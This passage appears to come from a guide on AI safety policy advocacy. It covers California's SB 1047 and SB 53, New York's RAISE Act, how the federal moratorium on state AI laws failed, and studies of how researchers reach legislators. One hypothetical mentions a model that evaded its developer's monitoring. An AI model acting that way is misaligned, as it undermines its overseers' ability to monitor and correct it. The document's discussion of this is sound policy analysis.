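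These reasons don't fully explain the veto, because the law he signed in 2025 has some of the same features. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 also defines a frontier model by computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it doesn't cover small, specialised models. The bills differ more in what they require of companies. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, instead of SB 1047's provisions on shutdown capability and liability for harm, SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents.

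This suggests that the burden on companies mattered at least as much as the definition. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley had opposed SB 1047, and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes that Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised its possible effects on innovation. Their opposition may plausibly have swayed Newsom, but his message doesn't mention it, and the public record isn't enough to tell. Other things had also changed by 2025. Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom had also recruited a group of AI experts, which he announced on the day of the veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) says that SB 53 followed the group's recommendations,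 which brought it closer to the empirical basis Newsom had asked for.

SB 1047 was probably not a misjudgment. It passed both chambers and failed only because Governor Newsom vetoed it, so its supporters had reason to think it could become law. The attempt may also have helped SB 53 later. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and the expert group might not have existed without the veto. If Wiener had started with SB 53, it could have looked like the extreme option. In the numerical example, this effect can make an ambitious request worthwhile, although we can't tell from one case how large it is.

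KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that business groups still opposed the narrower bill, despite the concession described in the headline. Some of the industry's largest names spent millions of dollars on a late campaign against it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Researchers who narrow a proposal shouldn't expect its opponents to give up. Narrowing is more useful for winning over someone between the two sides, who in this case was the governor.

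New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In other words, she doubted that companies could tell what they had to do, which is similar to the contest judge's criticism. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53.

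According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version of the act drops the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and sets lower fines, but keeps the requirement that companies report incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the loss more mildly, saying that the core transparency requirements survived largely intact. It says the main change was that fewer developers have extra duties, because the act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

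| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | Signed in September 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours |
| State body | A new Board of Frontier Models | The existing emergency office, which receives incident reports | The existing financial regulator, which can write and enforce rules |

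SB 53 seems to have partly blocked stronger laws and partly prepared the way for them. It gave Hochul a weaker model for cutting back the RAISE Act. Without it, New York might have kept more of its own bill, or Hochul might have vetoed the bill outright, as Newsom had done with SB 1047. Both laws can also be revised. Under SB 53, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's main definitions, and New York's regulator can write new rules under the RAISE Act. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Outside assessment is one of the things New York gave up, so SB 53 at least did not prevent California from going further.

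According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had proposed three major frontier AI bills by 4 December 2026 (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act), but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

### Do advocates hold back too much?

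Some advocates think the usual mistake is too much caution. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) argues that people who fear human extinction from AI have spent a decade finding respectable reasons not to tell politicians about it. Alfour devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Experts had warned the group that such topics lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can safely discuss. Alfour replies that most lawmakers had never heard the case, and that 112 British lawmakers have backed the campaign since ControlAI began briefing them.

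The "spectre" in the title is a process with no single person or group behind it. Each alternative to speaking plainly, such as testing models or raising awareness of a less alarming topic, is defensible by itself, but together they leave the main message undelivered. Alfour would put off "practical compromises" until politicians know about the risk. He also considers it dishonest, whatever the results, for people who work on AI policy and believe in the risk not to make that belief clear.

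Several commenters on the post doubted that signatures show the method works. One argued that attention and information may be enough to get a politician to sign a vague statement, but that politicians won't pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money unless they accept the worldview behind it. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public political actions, each harder and more important than the last, which is an incremental strategy despite its blunt message.

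*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) gives a more detailed example of holding back. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risks, and tells readers to discount his argument because of that role. About ten civil society organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation and invited CeSIA to sign it. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, yet the submission repeatedly mentioned "unacceptable risks" without naming one, not even cyberattacks.

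The organisations wanted the document to gain them access, and they worried that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in. Segerie calls this a defensible bet by thoughtful people. He hesitated for two weeks and pushed for the document to name the risks, but CeSIA eventually declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named them. He admits to similar caution at home, where CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, a decision he now regrets.

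He also counted words in the 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. These figures are weak evidence of self-censorship. The count used exact words, and a reader who looked for other wordings found concerns about loss of control in about 7% of submissions. Many organisations may also have left out extinction because they don't expect it. The joint submission is better evidence, because its authors had said elsewhere what they feared.

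Others think that advocates already talk too much about catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a newcomer to the field, cites a Gallup poll from October 2025 in which 80% of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Legislation has still stalled or weakened in several countries, and the piece suggests that the emphasis on extinction may be part of the reason. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that safety advocates spent too long working in private and should start from what voters already feel. These writers and Segerie may have different audiences in mind, since a group can warn the public about extinction and still leave it out of a submission to officials.

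Much of the dispute goes away if one separates how researchers describe the problem from what they ask for. A researcher can tell a senator that advanced AI might kill a great many people and then ask only for a rule on incident reports. Alfour and Segerie mainly want people to be frank about the danger. The arguments for partial laws are about how much to ask for, and Alfour's own series of steps is compatible with them.

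That leaves the ten organisations' bet that naming a danger can lose them even a small request. The bet is most likely to be right when officials have other reasons to support the request. For example, they can support incident reports because they worry about hackers, and Segerie accepts that one needn't be "maximally blunt" in a first meeting if holding back could win a recommendation of that kind. Silence made less sense in the joint submission, because a document about unacceptable risks gives its readers little to act on if it names none.

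Leaving out a danger also causes problems later. Segerie argues that a recommendation adopted without its reasons is brittle, because nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether an incident rule covers a model that evaded its developer's monitoring without harming anyone. An official who supported the rule only because of hackers may see no reason to include this case. Researchers who leave out a danger at the first meeting should therefore plan to explain it before officials write the detailed rules, and answer truthfully if asked sooner.

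A partial law is usually better when a bill is already moving, the parts that would survive are useful on their own, and the law leaves room for revision. SB 53 fits that description fairly well. An ambitious proposal makes more sense when no decision is near and the aim is to get people used to an idea, as with Moss and Leo's napkin in 2011. It can also be right when a compromise would override stronger laws elsewhere or remove the clause that makes the rest work. In those cases, the researcher should be able to name the law that would be overridden or the clause that matters, so that a staffer who knows the bill can check whether the objection is sound.

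## What do newcomers overlook in the way decisions are made?

A proposal that most legislators would accept can still fail because it went to the wrong committee, or reached the right one after the deadline for amendments. Newcomers may not find out that this happened. A journal editor will return a paper that doesn't suit the journal, but a staffer who receives a proposal the office can't act on may simply thank the sender.

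### Getting an idea into American law

Newcomers often overlook how committee jurisdiction limits what a legislator can do about AI. Each congressional committee handles particular subjects, and its name can be a poor guide to what they are. The Commerce Department runs the export controls on advanced chips, but bills about those controls go to the Banking Committee in the Senate and to Foreign Affairs in the House. A researcher who spends the spring explaining chip smuggling to the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee may convince everyone there without reaching anybody who can advance a bill. A bill's wording also affects which committees handle it. Adding a tax credit to a bill on AI testing will probably bring in the tax committees, which gives another chair the chance to stop it.

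Newcomers also often overlook that Congress can create a programme without funding it. Usually one law authorises the programme, often with a suggested budget, and a separate appropriations law provides the money, normally for one year. The amounts can differ widely. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated only about $9 billion. A researcher who wants to raise the American testing centre's $10 million budget could therefore win a new authorisation law without getting the centre any more money. The request has to go to the appropriations subcommittees that cover the Commerce Department. It should name an account and an amount, and arrive early in the year, when congressional offices collect such requests.

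Most bills in Congress never get their own debate or vote, which researchers also tend to overlook. The bills Congress most needs to pass are the annual defence bill and the ones that keep the government funded, so people with smaller proposals try to get them written into one of these. Policy people call these bills vehicles. A newcomer who waits for a vote on a stand-alone bill may miss the weeks when committee staff decide what goes into the defence bill.

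Newcomers may also regard drafting as clerical work that happens after the real decision. Shaikh, the RAND analyst, thinks researchers overvalue neutral assessments and reports that frame a debate, when policymakers want specific recommendations or even draft legislative language. Congress's lawyers do the final drafting, but somebody has to tell them what the law should do. If a researcher recommends that developers share their test results with the government, a staffer still has to decide which developers, which results, which agency receives them and whether it may publish them. A company's lobbyist has probably thought about these choices, even if the researcher hasn't.

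### Rules, clearance and other governments

Many laws leave the difficult details to an agency, but some newcomers stop paying attention once the president signs the bill. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, often for 30 to 60 days, and answers the significant ones before it issues a final rule. Newcomers tend to treat commenting like signing a petition, where numbers count, but a thousand identical emails may matter less than one comment showing that a proposed safety test gives different results for the same model on different days. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so officials have a legal reason to read that comment carefully. Researchers who skip this stage miss one of the few places where the government has to respond to technical evidence. There are exceptions, such as several chip export rules that the Commerce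 Department put into force before taking comments.

An official who likes an idea can rarely approve it alone. Before a department sends Congress a draft bill or issues a major rule, the White House's Office of Management and Budget usually circulates the text to other departments. The Commerce Department might support security checks on AI data centres, for example, while the Energy Department worries about its own laboratories and the Defense Department about its contractors. A newcomer who heard "yes" from a Commerce official in March may feel betrayed when a weaker version appears in August. The official probably meant it but was speaking for one department, and the newcomer should have asked in March who else had to agree.

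In the European Union, newcomers make a similar mistake when they wait for the public debate in Parliament. The Commission consults people before it proposes a law. Parliament and the national governments then each settle their own position, and negotiators from the three institutions agree on the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Important provisions can appear late. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the governments added them later, so someone who only answered the early consultation would have missed the argument. The act also left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from nearly 1,000 participants and published in July 2025. The code was probably a technical researcher's best opportunity to contribute in the whole process, because the drafters had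 to work out what a good model evaluation involves, but a newcomer might ignore it because signing it is voluntary for companies.

Newcomers to British policy are more likely to overrate Parliament. The government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so a bill from an ordinary MP seldom becomes law without its support, and most of the real argument happens earlier, among civil servants and between departments. A minister with a new policy normally has to write to colleagues for their agreement, which officials call a write-round. A bill then needs a place in a crowded parliamentary timetable. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, so researchers who spent that time drafting amendments could not use them. Guidance from existing regulators was a better route because it needs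 no new law.

### How the moratorium on state AI laws failed

Several of these procedures mattered in June 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House had put the ban into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. This was a reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the ban was unlikely to get that many.

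The Byrd Rule, however, keeps provisions out of reconciliation bills if they mainly concern something other than the budget, as Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains. A ban on state AI laws looks like such a provision, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition of federal funding. States that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, accepted this rewrite, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz's Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

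That ruling mattered because senators need 60 votes to waive the rule. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists a Medicaid amendment to the same bill, by Senator John Cornyn, that failed despite a vote of 56 to 44 in its favor.

But tying the ban to broadband gave its opponents a new argument. The federal government had already promised the states about $42 billion for broadband, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put all of it at risk. Cruz disagreed. On 26 June, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, addressed the question in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, a memo they did not originally intend to publish. They concluded that a court would most likely side with Cantwell.

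They also found a less obvious problem, which was that the text seemed to let private companies sue to stop a state from enforcing an AI law. They argued that a state's promise not to enforce such laws can be a condition of a grant, but a right for outsiders to sue can't be, so this part should fail the Byrd Rule. They suggested a fix for each problem. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reported on 27 June that the parliamentarian was reviewing the broadband question. News From The States reported that she ruled the same day that a narrower version could stay.

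Anyone who wanted to change the text now had very little time. On 23 June, Axios (2025) had reported that 20 hours of debate would be followed by a "vote-a-rama", in which senators vote on one amendment after another. Senators had to file amendments between the motion to take up the bill and the votes. Ed Markey, a Democrat, had already prepared an amendment to remove the ban.

On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most vocal Republican opponent, announced a deal with Cruz. According to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, the deal shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on several subjects, including children's online safety and publicity rights. Publicity rights mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects recording artists from AI imitations of their voices.

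At 9:55 that evening, Eastern time, LawAI published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which argued that the new text would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The text exempted those laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and the ELVIS Act would probably fail that test because it falls almost entirely on AI companies. One could try to read the phrase as covering only the last item in the list of exempt laws, but a comma separated it from the list, which suggested that it covered every item. Even if a court disagreed, companies would have had grounds for years of lawsuits.

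On Monday 30 June, more than 130 organisations, many of them concerned with child safety, wrote to the Senate's leaders to make the same argument about the ELVIS Act. Encode AI (2025) had announced a separate letter on Saturday, in which more than 140 groups opposed the original ten-year ban. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group that signed both, complained that the senators had written the compromise "without our input". Cruz had negotiated with Blackburn, but the groups whose approval would have helped her defend the deal opposed it.

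*US Senator Blackburn opposes latest proposal to pause state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reported at 10:28 pm that Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in trying to remove the whole provision.

On Tuesday 1 July, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise had collapsed, and withdrew it. Blackburn then offered the amendment she had written with Cantwell. Its only operative line was "Strike section 40012." The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 am, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis voted against it.

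Despite the final margin, the ban had a real chance of surviving on Sunday night. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, and the Texas Tribune had named four Republicans, including Blackburn, as the ban's most ardent opponents. Together that makes 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Other Republicans might have made up the difference, though, since Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski both cosponsored the final amendment.

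The most plausible account is that pressure from conservatives made Blackburn want a way out of the deal, and LawAI's legal argument gave her a good one. The news agency AP credits weeks of this pressure with changing her mind, including from governors, think tanks and an activist who urged a podcast's audience to phone their senators. Adam Thierer, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that hostility to Big Tech among Republicans made the difference. The timing also fits LawAI's analysis having changed her mind, and Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says that groups seized on the apparent loophole for Tennessee's laws, but neither shows that Blackburn read the analysis or that it moved her.

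Supporters of federal pre-emption (overriding state laws with national ones) have since tried other routes. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* describes a campaign against adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress passed without one. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told officials to list state AI laws for the attorney general to challenge, and again threatened states' broadband money. The three major frontier AI bills in Congress a year later would all leave stronger state laws in place.

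### Early and late research

LawAI could respond the same evening partly because it had already published two commentaries on the moratorium. Its lawyers knew the provision well enough to see how a few new words would change it. Someone who started reading on Sunday night would probably have finished after the vote. Even a prompt response could go out of date, as when R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed a deal that lasted about a day.

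Shaikh thinks it is very common for think tanks to deliver research after the decision it was meant to inform. He blames slow publication processes, slow replies from sponsors and the extra work that classified material requires. Researchers can do little about some of these delays, but they can plan for them. If a think tank needs two months to review a report and the committee votes in six weeks, the researcher should probably write a memo instead.

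Brundage described the opposite problem, work that is too early and abstract to use. He thinks access helps with timing because insiders can see a decision coming. He also recommends writing some short, informal pieces because they take less time. This is sensible, but a researcher who only reacts to the news will never have a detailed proposal ready when officials suddenly want one. Todd Moss and Ben Leo's blueprint for a development agency was also early, but it was specific enough for officials to use when they needed it.

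A project that no official needs today can be worth doing if it contains something officials will need later, such as a tested definition or a cost estimate. A general essay on why governments should take AI seriously is less likely to keep its value, because an official who later has to write a rule will still need a definition.

### Where research drops out in California

For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) interviewed 24 people about health policy in California, including when people in the legislature use research. Three were legislators, 12 worked in legislators' offices, six were legislative researchers and three were outside experts. Nearly all the interviews were in the summer of 2019.

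The interviewees thought that non-partisan research was used mostly in the policy committees, which examine what a bill would do. Elsewhere in the process they thought it was badly underused, for different reasons at different points:

- **Before a hearing**, the committee's chair decides which bills to consider and picks the expert witnesses. One interviewee complained that Democrats simply cancelled informational hearings when the other side suggested witnesses of its own.
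- **At a hearing**, members may have 25 to 30 bills to get through. They have little time to check the evidence themselves, and lobbyists answer questions faster than academics do.
- **In the budget**, the governor's revised plan arrives in May with thousands of pages and new ideas, shortly before the legislature has to pass it.
- **At the vote**, chairs recommend how to vote and party leaders put pressure on members. A legislator who votes against the party because of a study may lose office funding.

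A researcher should probably try to reach committee staff before the hearing, because a study that arrives just before the final vote has to compete with instructions from party leaders, however good it is. The staff may also need help understanding it. One legislative researcher with a social science degree said they don't use research they can't digest, and that this makes lobbyists "really helpful".

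The study's interviewees expected more from independent bodies than from teaching academics to communicate or legislators to read research, partly because staff leave so often that personal contacts don't last. They praised the California Health Benefits Review Program, a university-based group that analyses every proposed health insurance mandate and makes no recommendations. Legislators of both parties trusted its numbers enough to debate the policy rather than the numbers. A newcomer who learns all the procedures may therefore achieve less than a legislature that funds a group like this.

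The study covers only one state and one subject, and Ashtari and colleagues recorded what people said about research without following particular bills to check their accounts. Legislators and staff may also find it easier to blame the timetable than their own choices. But they were describing their daily work, so their account of when they have time to read is probably better than an outsider's guess.

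### When procedure becomes an excuse

Respect for procedure can make people too cautious. There is nearly always a reason to wait, such as a busy committee, a closed budget or a bill that is wrong for the proposal. Each reason may be true, but a researcher who accepts all of them will never propose anything. Insiders can also cite procedure to avoid saying that they dislike an idea, and newcomers have trouble recognizing when this is happening.

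The rules are also less fixed than they sound, and party leaders who want something badly enough can sometimes get past a procedure that would stop anyone else. During the moratorium fight, the Senate voted twice, by 53 to 47, to uphold rulings that the main text of the tax and spending bill complied with the Byrd Rule. The bill's supporters got their reading of the rule with fewer votes than they would have needed to waive it.

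Procedural skill didn't save the moratorium either. Cruz chaired the relevant committee, had the White House's support and found a way past the Byrd Rule, but still lost. The people who phoned their senators didn't have to know what the Byrd Rule was, but they needed someone in the Senate to offer an amendment at the right time, and Cantwell, Markey and Blackburn knew how to do that.

Researchers can also get procedural help from others, such as the former congressional staff who work at law firms, lobbying firms and advocacy groups. A Covington lawyer who writes for Inside Privacy advertises having secured a last-minute amendment to a California financial law for a client. In the moratorium fight, LawAI did legal work that few machine-learning researchers could have done themselves. A researcher may do better to spend a month improving a safety test than learning how to draft a bill.

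Relying on specialists works well for organisations with money or good partners, and less well for a fellow working alone in a Senate office. Even a researcher with a lawyer has to know enough to call the lawyer in time and to say which parts of a proposal the technical case depends on. Someone can learn in an afternoon which committee handles a subject and when it next makes decisions, but learning to draft a clause that will survive in court takes years, so that work is usually worth leaving to a specialist.

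## How much do relationships matter?

When a researcher sends a proposal to the right committee at the right time, a staffer still has to read it and believe it. Practitioners say staffers are much more likely to do so if they already know the researcher. Their reasons are plausible, and one experiment in Congress partly supports them.

### What a working relationship does

Any message to an official competes with many others. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue from December 2023, Akash and hath estimated that a staffer's priority list has about 100 items. A staffer is more likely to open an email if they recognise the sender's name, and a sender who knows the office is more likely to write about something it is working on that week.

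The staffer then has to decide whether to believe the message, often without any way to check it. If a researcher warns that an amendment would exempt nearly every large model from a bill, the staffer may remember how the researcher's earlier claims turned out. If half of all technical sources were right 90% of the time and the other half were right 50% of the time, a stranger's claim would have a 70% chance of being right. After five correct claims, the chance for the sixth would be 88%. If one of the five was wrong, it would be only 77%. With these made-up numbers, a single error cancels almost three correct claims, so a researcher who doesn't know the answer to a staffer's question should say so instead of guessing.

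Contacts also give early warning of objections. Long before the Energy for Growth Hub publishes an idea, Todd Moss tests it on people in government who have the problem it is meant to solve. He told the Horizon Institute for Public Service that they usually say it will never work and give two reasons. He comes back with an answer to each, and after a few rounds a sceptic often becomes an ally, as Senator Corker did with the development agency. A researcher without such contacts may first hear those objections at a hearing, when it is too late to change the proposal.

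Officials often settle a question before the meeting that is supposed to decide it. Moss says that anyone who walks in wanting a result, without knowing what everybody there thinks, has "already lost". He describes a scientist at a meeting of several agencies who doesn't recognize 20 of the 25 people in the room and has no idea what is going on. The scientist may give an excellent presentation and still change nothing, because the people who disagreed made their deal the day before.

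Much of this bargaining goes on inside government. On Moss's first day at the State Department, his boss, Jendayi Frazer, told him that "the enemy is right here in the building". He didn't understand her then, but he later concluded that the hard part of foreign policy was getting the department and the rest of the American government to agree, and that persuading foreign leaders mattered less. Outsiders can help because they often hear what one agency is planning before people in another agency do. Moss trades such news, sometimes with people he has known since they were interns, but an adviser who repeats something confidential can lose the contact for good.

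Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025), in *Troubling translation*, reach a similar conclusion to Moss's, but about AI. They study sociotechnical research, which looks at AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Using two case studies, they argue that the usual advice to translate such research into language policymakers understand overlooks how complicated policymaking is, and that research gets into AI governance through meaningful relationships as well as translation. Three of the four work at Data & Society, an institute that does this kind of research, so they know the work well but are judging their own field's methods. Case studies can show how a contact helped, but not what would have happened without it.

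### An experiment with 96 congressional offices

A randomised trial in child and family policy, published in 2021, comes closer to answering that question. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers either to a programme called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration or to control groups.

In the programme, a trained go-between first met an office's staff to find out what they were working on and what evidence they needed. The team then chose researchers with the right expertise from a network it had trained, and arranged for them to meet the staff. A meeting could lead to a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill. The team forbade lobbying and taught the researchers the rules on it. It hoped offices would keep calling the researchers after the first request.

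The control offices got publicly available resources based on research, but no matching. The control researchers got a conventional training course on policy engagement, with fixed materials. The trial therefore compared personal help with the sort of material that universities and think tanks already send out.

Crowley and colleagues surveyed the staff and read the bills that the offices introduced in the six months after the programme began in April 2019. Of the 405 child and family bills, 108 contained language about research.

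| Outcome | Programme offices compared with control offices |
| --- | --- |
| Introduced a child and family bill with research language | 23% more offices |
| Introduced a child and family bill without research language | 21% fewer offices |
| Introduced any child and family bill | No difference |
| Value placed on research for understanding issues | 7% higher |
| Value placed on research for making policy decisions directly | No significant difference |
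| Value placed on research for defending or attacking existing proposals | No significant difference |

About 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the 23% difference is in percentage points and the two groups were equal in size, roughly 77% of programme offices and 54% of control offices did so, a gap of about 11 offices. The groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. Because chance decided which offices got help, the result can't be due to keener offices seeking out researchers.

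The trial is good evidence that personal help can change what an office writes, but research language in a bill is a loose measure of whether the office used research. The team counted bills that called for new studies as well as bills that cited findings, so a bill ordering a two-year study of child poverty would count even if its sponsor had ignored existing research on the subject. The trial also did not measure whether any of the bills became law or whether a government did anything differently.

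In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, Crowley and Scott cite a review of 30 years of federal behavioural health bills. Bills that referred to scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law as those that did not. Juvenile justice bills that named a type of study were 65% more likely to get out of committee. These are only correlations, and a senator who is serious about passing a bill probably gives it to experienced staff, who add the evidence and also line up the votes.

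The 7% difference comes from the staff's own answers and is roughly the gap between 4.0 and 4.3 on the survey's five-point scale. Staff who had just received free help may have wanted to be polite about research. But politeness alone would probably also have raised their answers about using research to make decisions directly, and the trial found no significant difference there. With fewer than 100 offices, it could have missed a small one. On this evidence, a few months of contact may change how staff think about a subject without making them any readier to let research settle a decision, which should worry a researcher who wants a particular clause in a law. Crowley and colleagues suggest that their programme encourages open-ended conversation more than answers to specific questions.

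The trial also cannot separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of the help that came with it. Offices in the programme were asked what they needed and received material written for them and quick answers. They might have responded just as well to a tailored memo from a stranger. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment on sending research to state legislators. Those who received the programme's support mentioned research in over 20% more of their social media posts than the control group did. That makes it more plausible that some of the benefit in Congress came from useful material arriving at a good time.

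Six months is also a short time to build trust. An earlier study by the same research centre followed more than 400 community leaders for about five years, while some of them worked together on preventing drug abuse among young people. Those in the joint programme were twice as likely as the control group to identify a method with good evidence behind it. This supports the idea that long cooperation helps, but town officials and school leaders who run prevention programmes do very different work from Senate staff.

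Crowley and Scott helped to develop the programme they were testing. Scott and colleagues also point to an independent ethnography, a study based on close observation, which found that offices valued direct contact with researchers and planned to continue it. Nobody seems to have repeated the congressional trial with AI policy, so the 23% gain is a poor forecast for AI. The effect could be smaller because AI companies employ lobbyists who will dispute what a researcher says, or larger because many offices know so little about the subject.

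### What happened to the researchers

By the end of the trial, the control researchers knew less about the lobbying rules than at the start, saw less value in policy work for their own research, and did less of it. In the programme group, knowledge and perceived value rose, and the amount of policy work did not fall significantly. So the programme mainly kept researchers from withdrawing from policy work. Many of the researchers felt that politicians were attacking science at the time, which may explain why those in the control group became discouraged.

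Crowley and Scott add that researchers from racial and ethnic minorities had been less likely to work with policymakers before the trial, and that those who took part reported the greatest benefits. If so, some people who would have been good at the work may have been held back because no one had introduced them to policymakers.

The time required was modest. In a pilot with ten offices, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering 79 requests, or under four hours per request. That excludes the time spent by intermediaries, who found the offices, arranged the meetings and worked out what the staff wanted. A researcher with a full-time job can't easily do all this alone, so the pilot is a better argument for finding a good intermediary than for making many contacts.

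### Starting without contacts

Akash had little policy experience when he went to Washington in May 2023. He was working on AI governance for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and wanted to know what officials would think of ideas such as licensing advanced AI systems. Before going, he asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Few people in the field had spoken to congressional staff about AI risk, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

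He emailed technology staffers he had never met, and in two months held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Many were eager to learn and asked basic questions, such as how a large language model differs from other AI. He also met two members of Congress through their staff. Many people asked whether he had draft legislation, which he didn't. In hindsight, he would have brought some, along with a one-page summary, because his main document was more than 20 pages long.

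By his count, only about four of these staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill, or roughly one for every 15 meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them. He introduced some of the sympathetic staffers to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. According to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, the group later met more than 50 staffers while drafting a model bill.

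So a newcomer doesn't always need an introduction. ControlAI also began briefing British lawmakers without contacts. But Akash arrived a few months after ChatGPT had made people eager to understand AI, and he doubted he would have got so many meetings on another issue. Congressional staff have since had years of visits from companies and advocates, so a cold email that only offers to explain AI would probably do worse today.

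The meetings may also have been worth less than their number suggests. A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 pointed out that Akash never mentioned committees or their chairs, and argued that the least powerful members of Congress are the easiest to meet and have staff who are good at making visitors feel heard. Akash agreed that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone with a specific bill. He had also admitted that his meetings were hard to judge, because staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell a visitor that the hour was wasted.

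He trusted what staffers did afterwards more. A minority sent him work their offices were drafting, introduced him to colleagues or kept asking him questions. Staffers have little reason to do any of this out of politeness, so these actions are better signs of a working relationship than a friendly conversation is.

Even a real relationship is of little use to someone with nothing to ask for. Another commenter knew someone who had been gaining influence in government but left for research because people in AI governance had few requests for the government to act on. Akash similarly worried that funders and colleagues might give too much power to people who are good at making contacts but never use them to change a policy.

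### Who gets the meetings

If relationships matter, people who can't get meetings are at a disadvantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Industry and trade associations had 84, civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their closest staff.

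The European Parliament was less one-sided. Its members registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Of these, 185 (67%) were with industry and trade associations, up from 56% over the period 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%.

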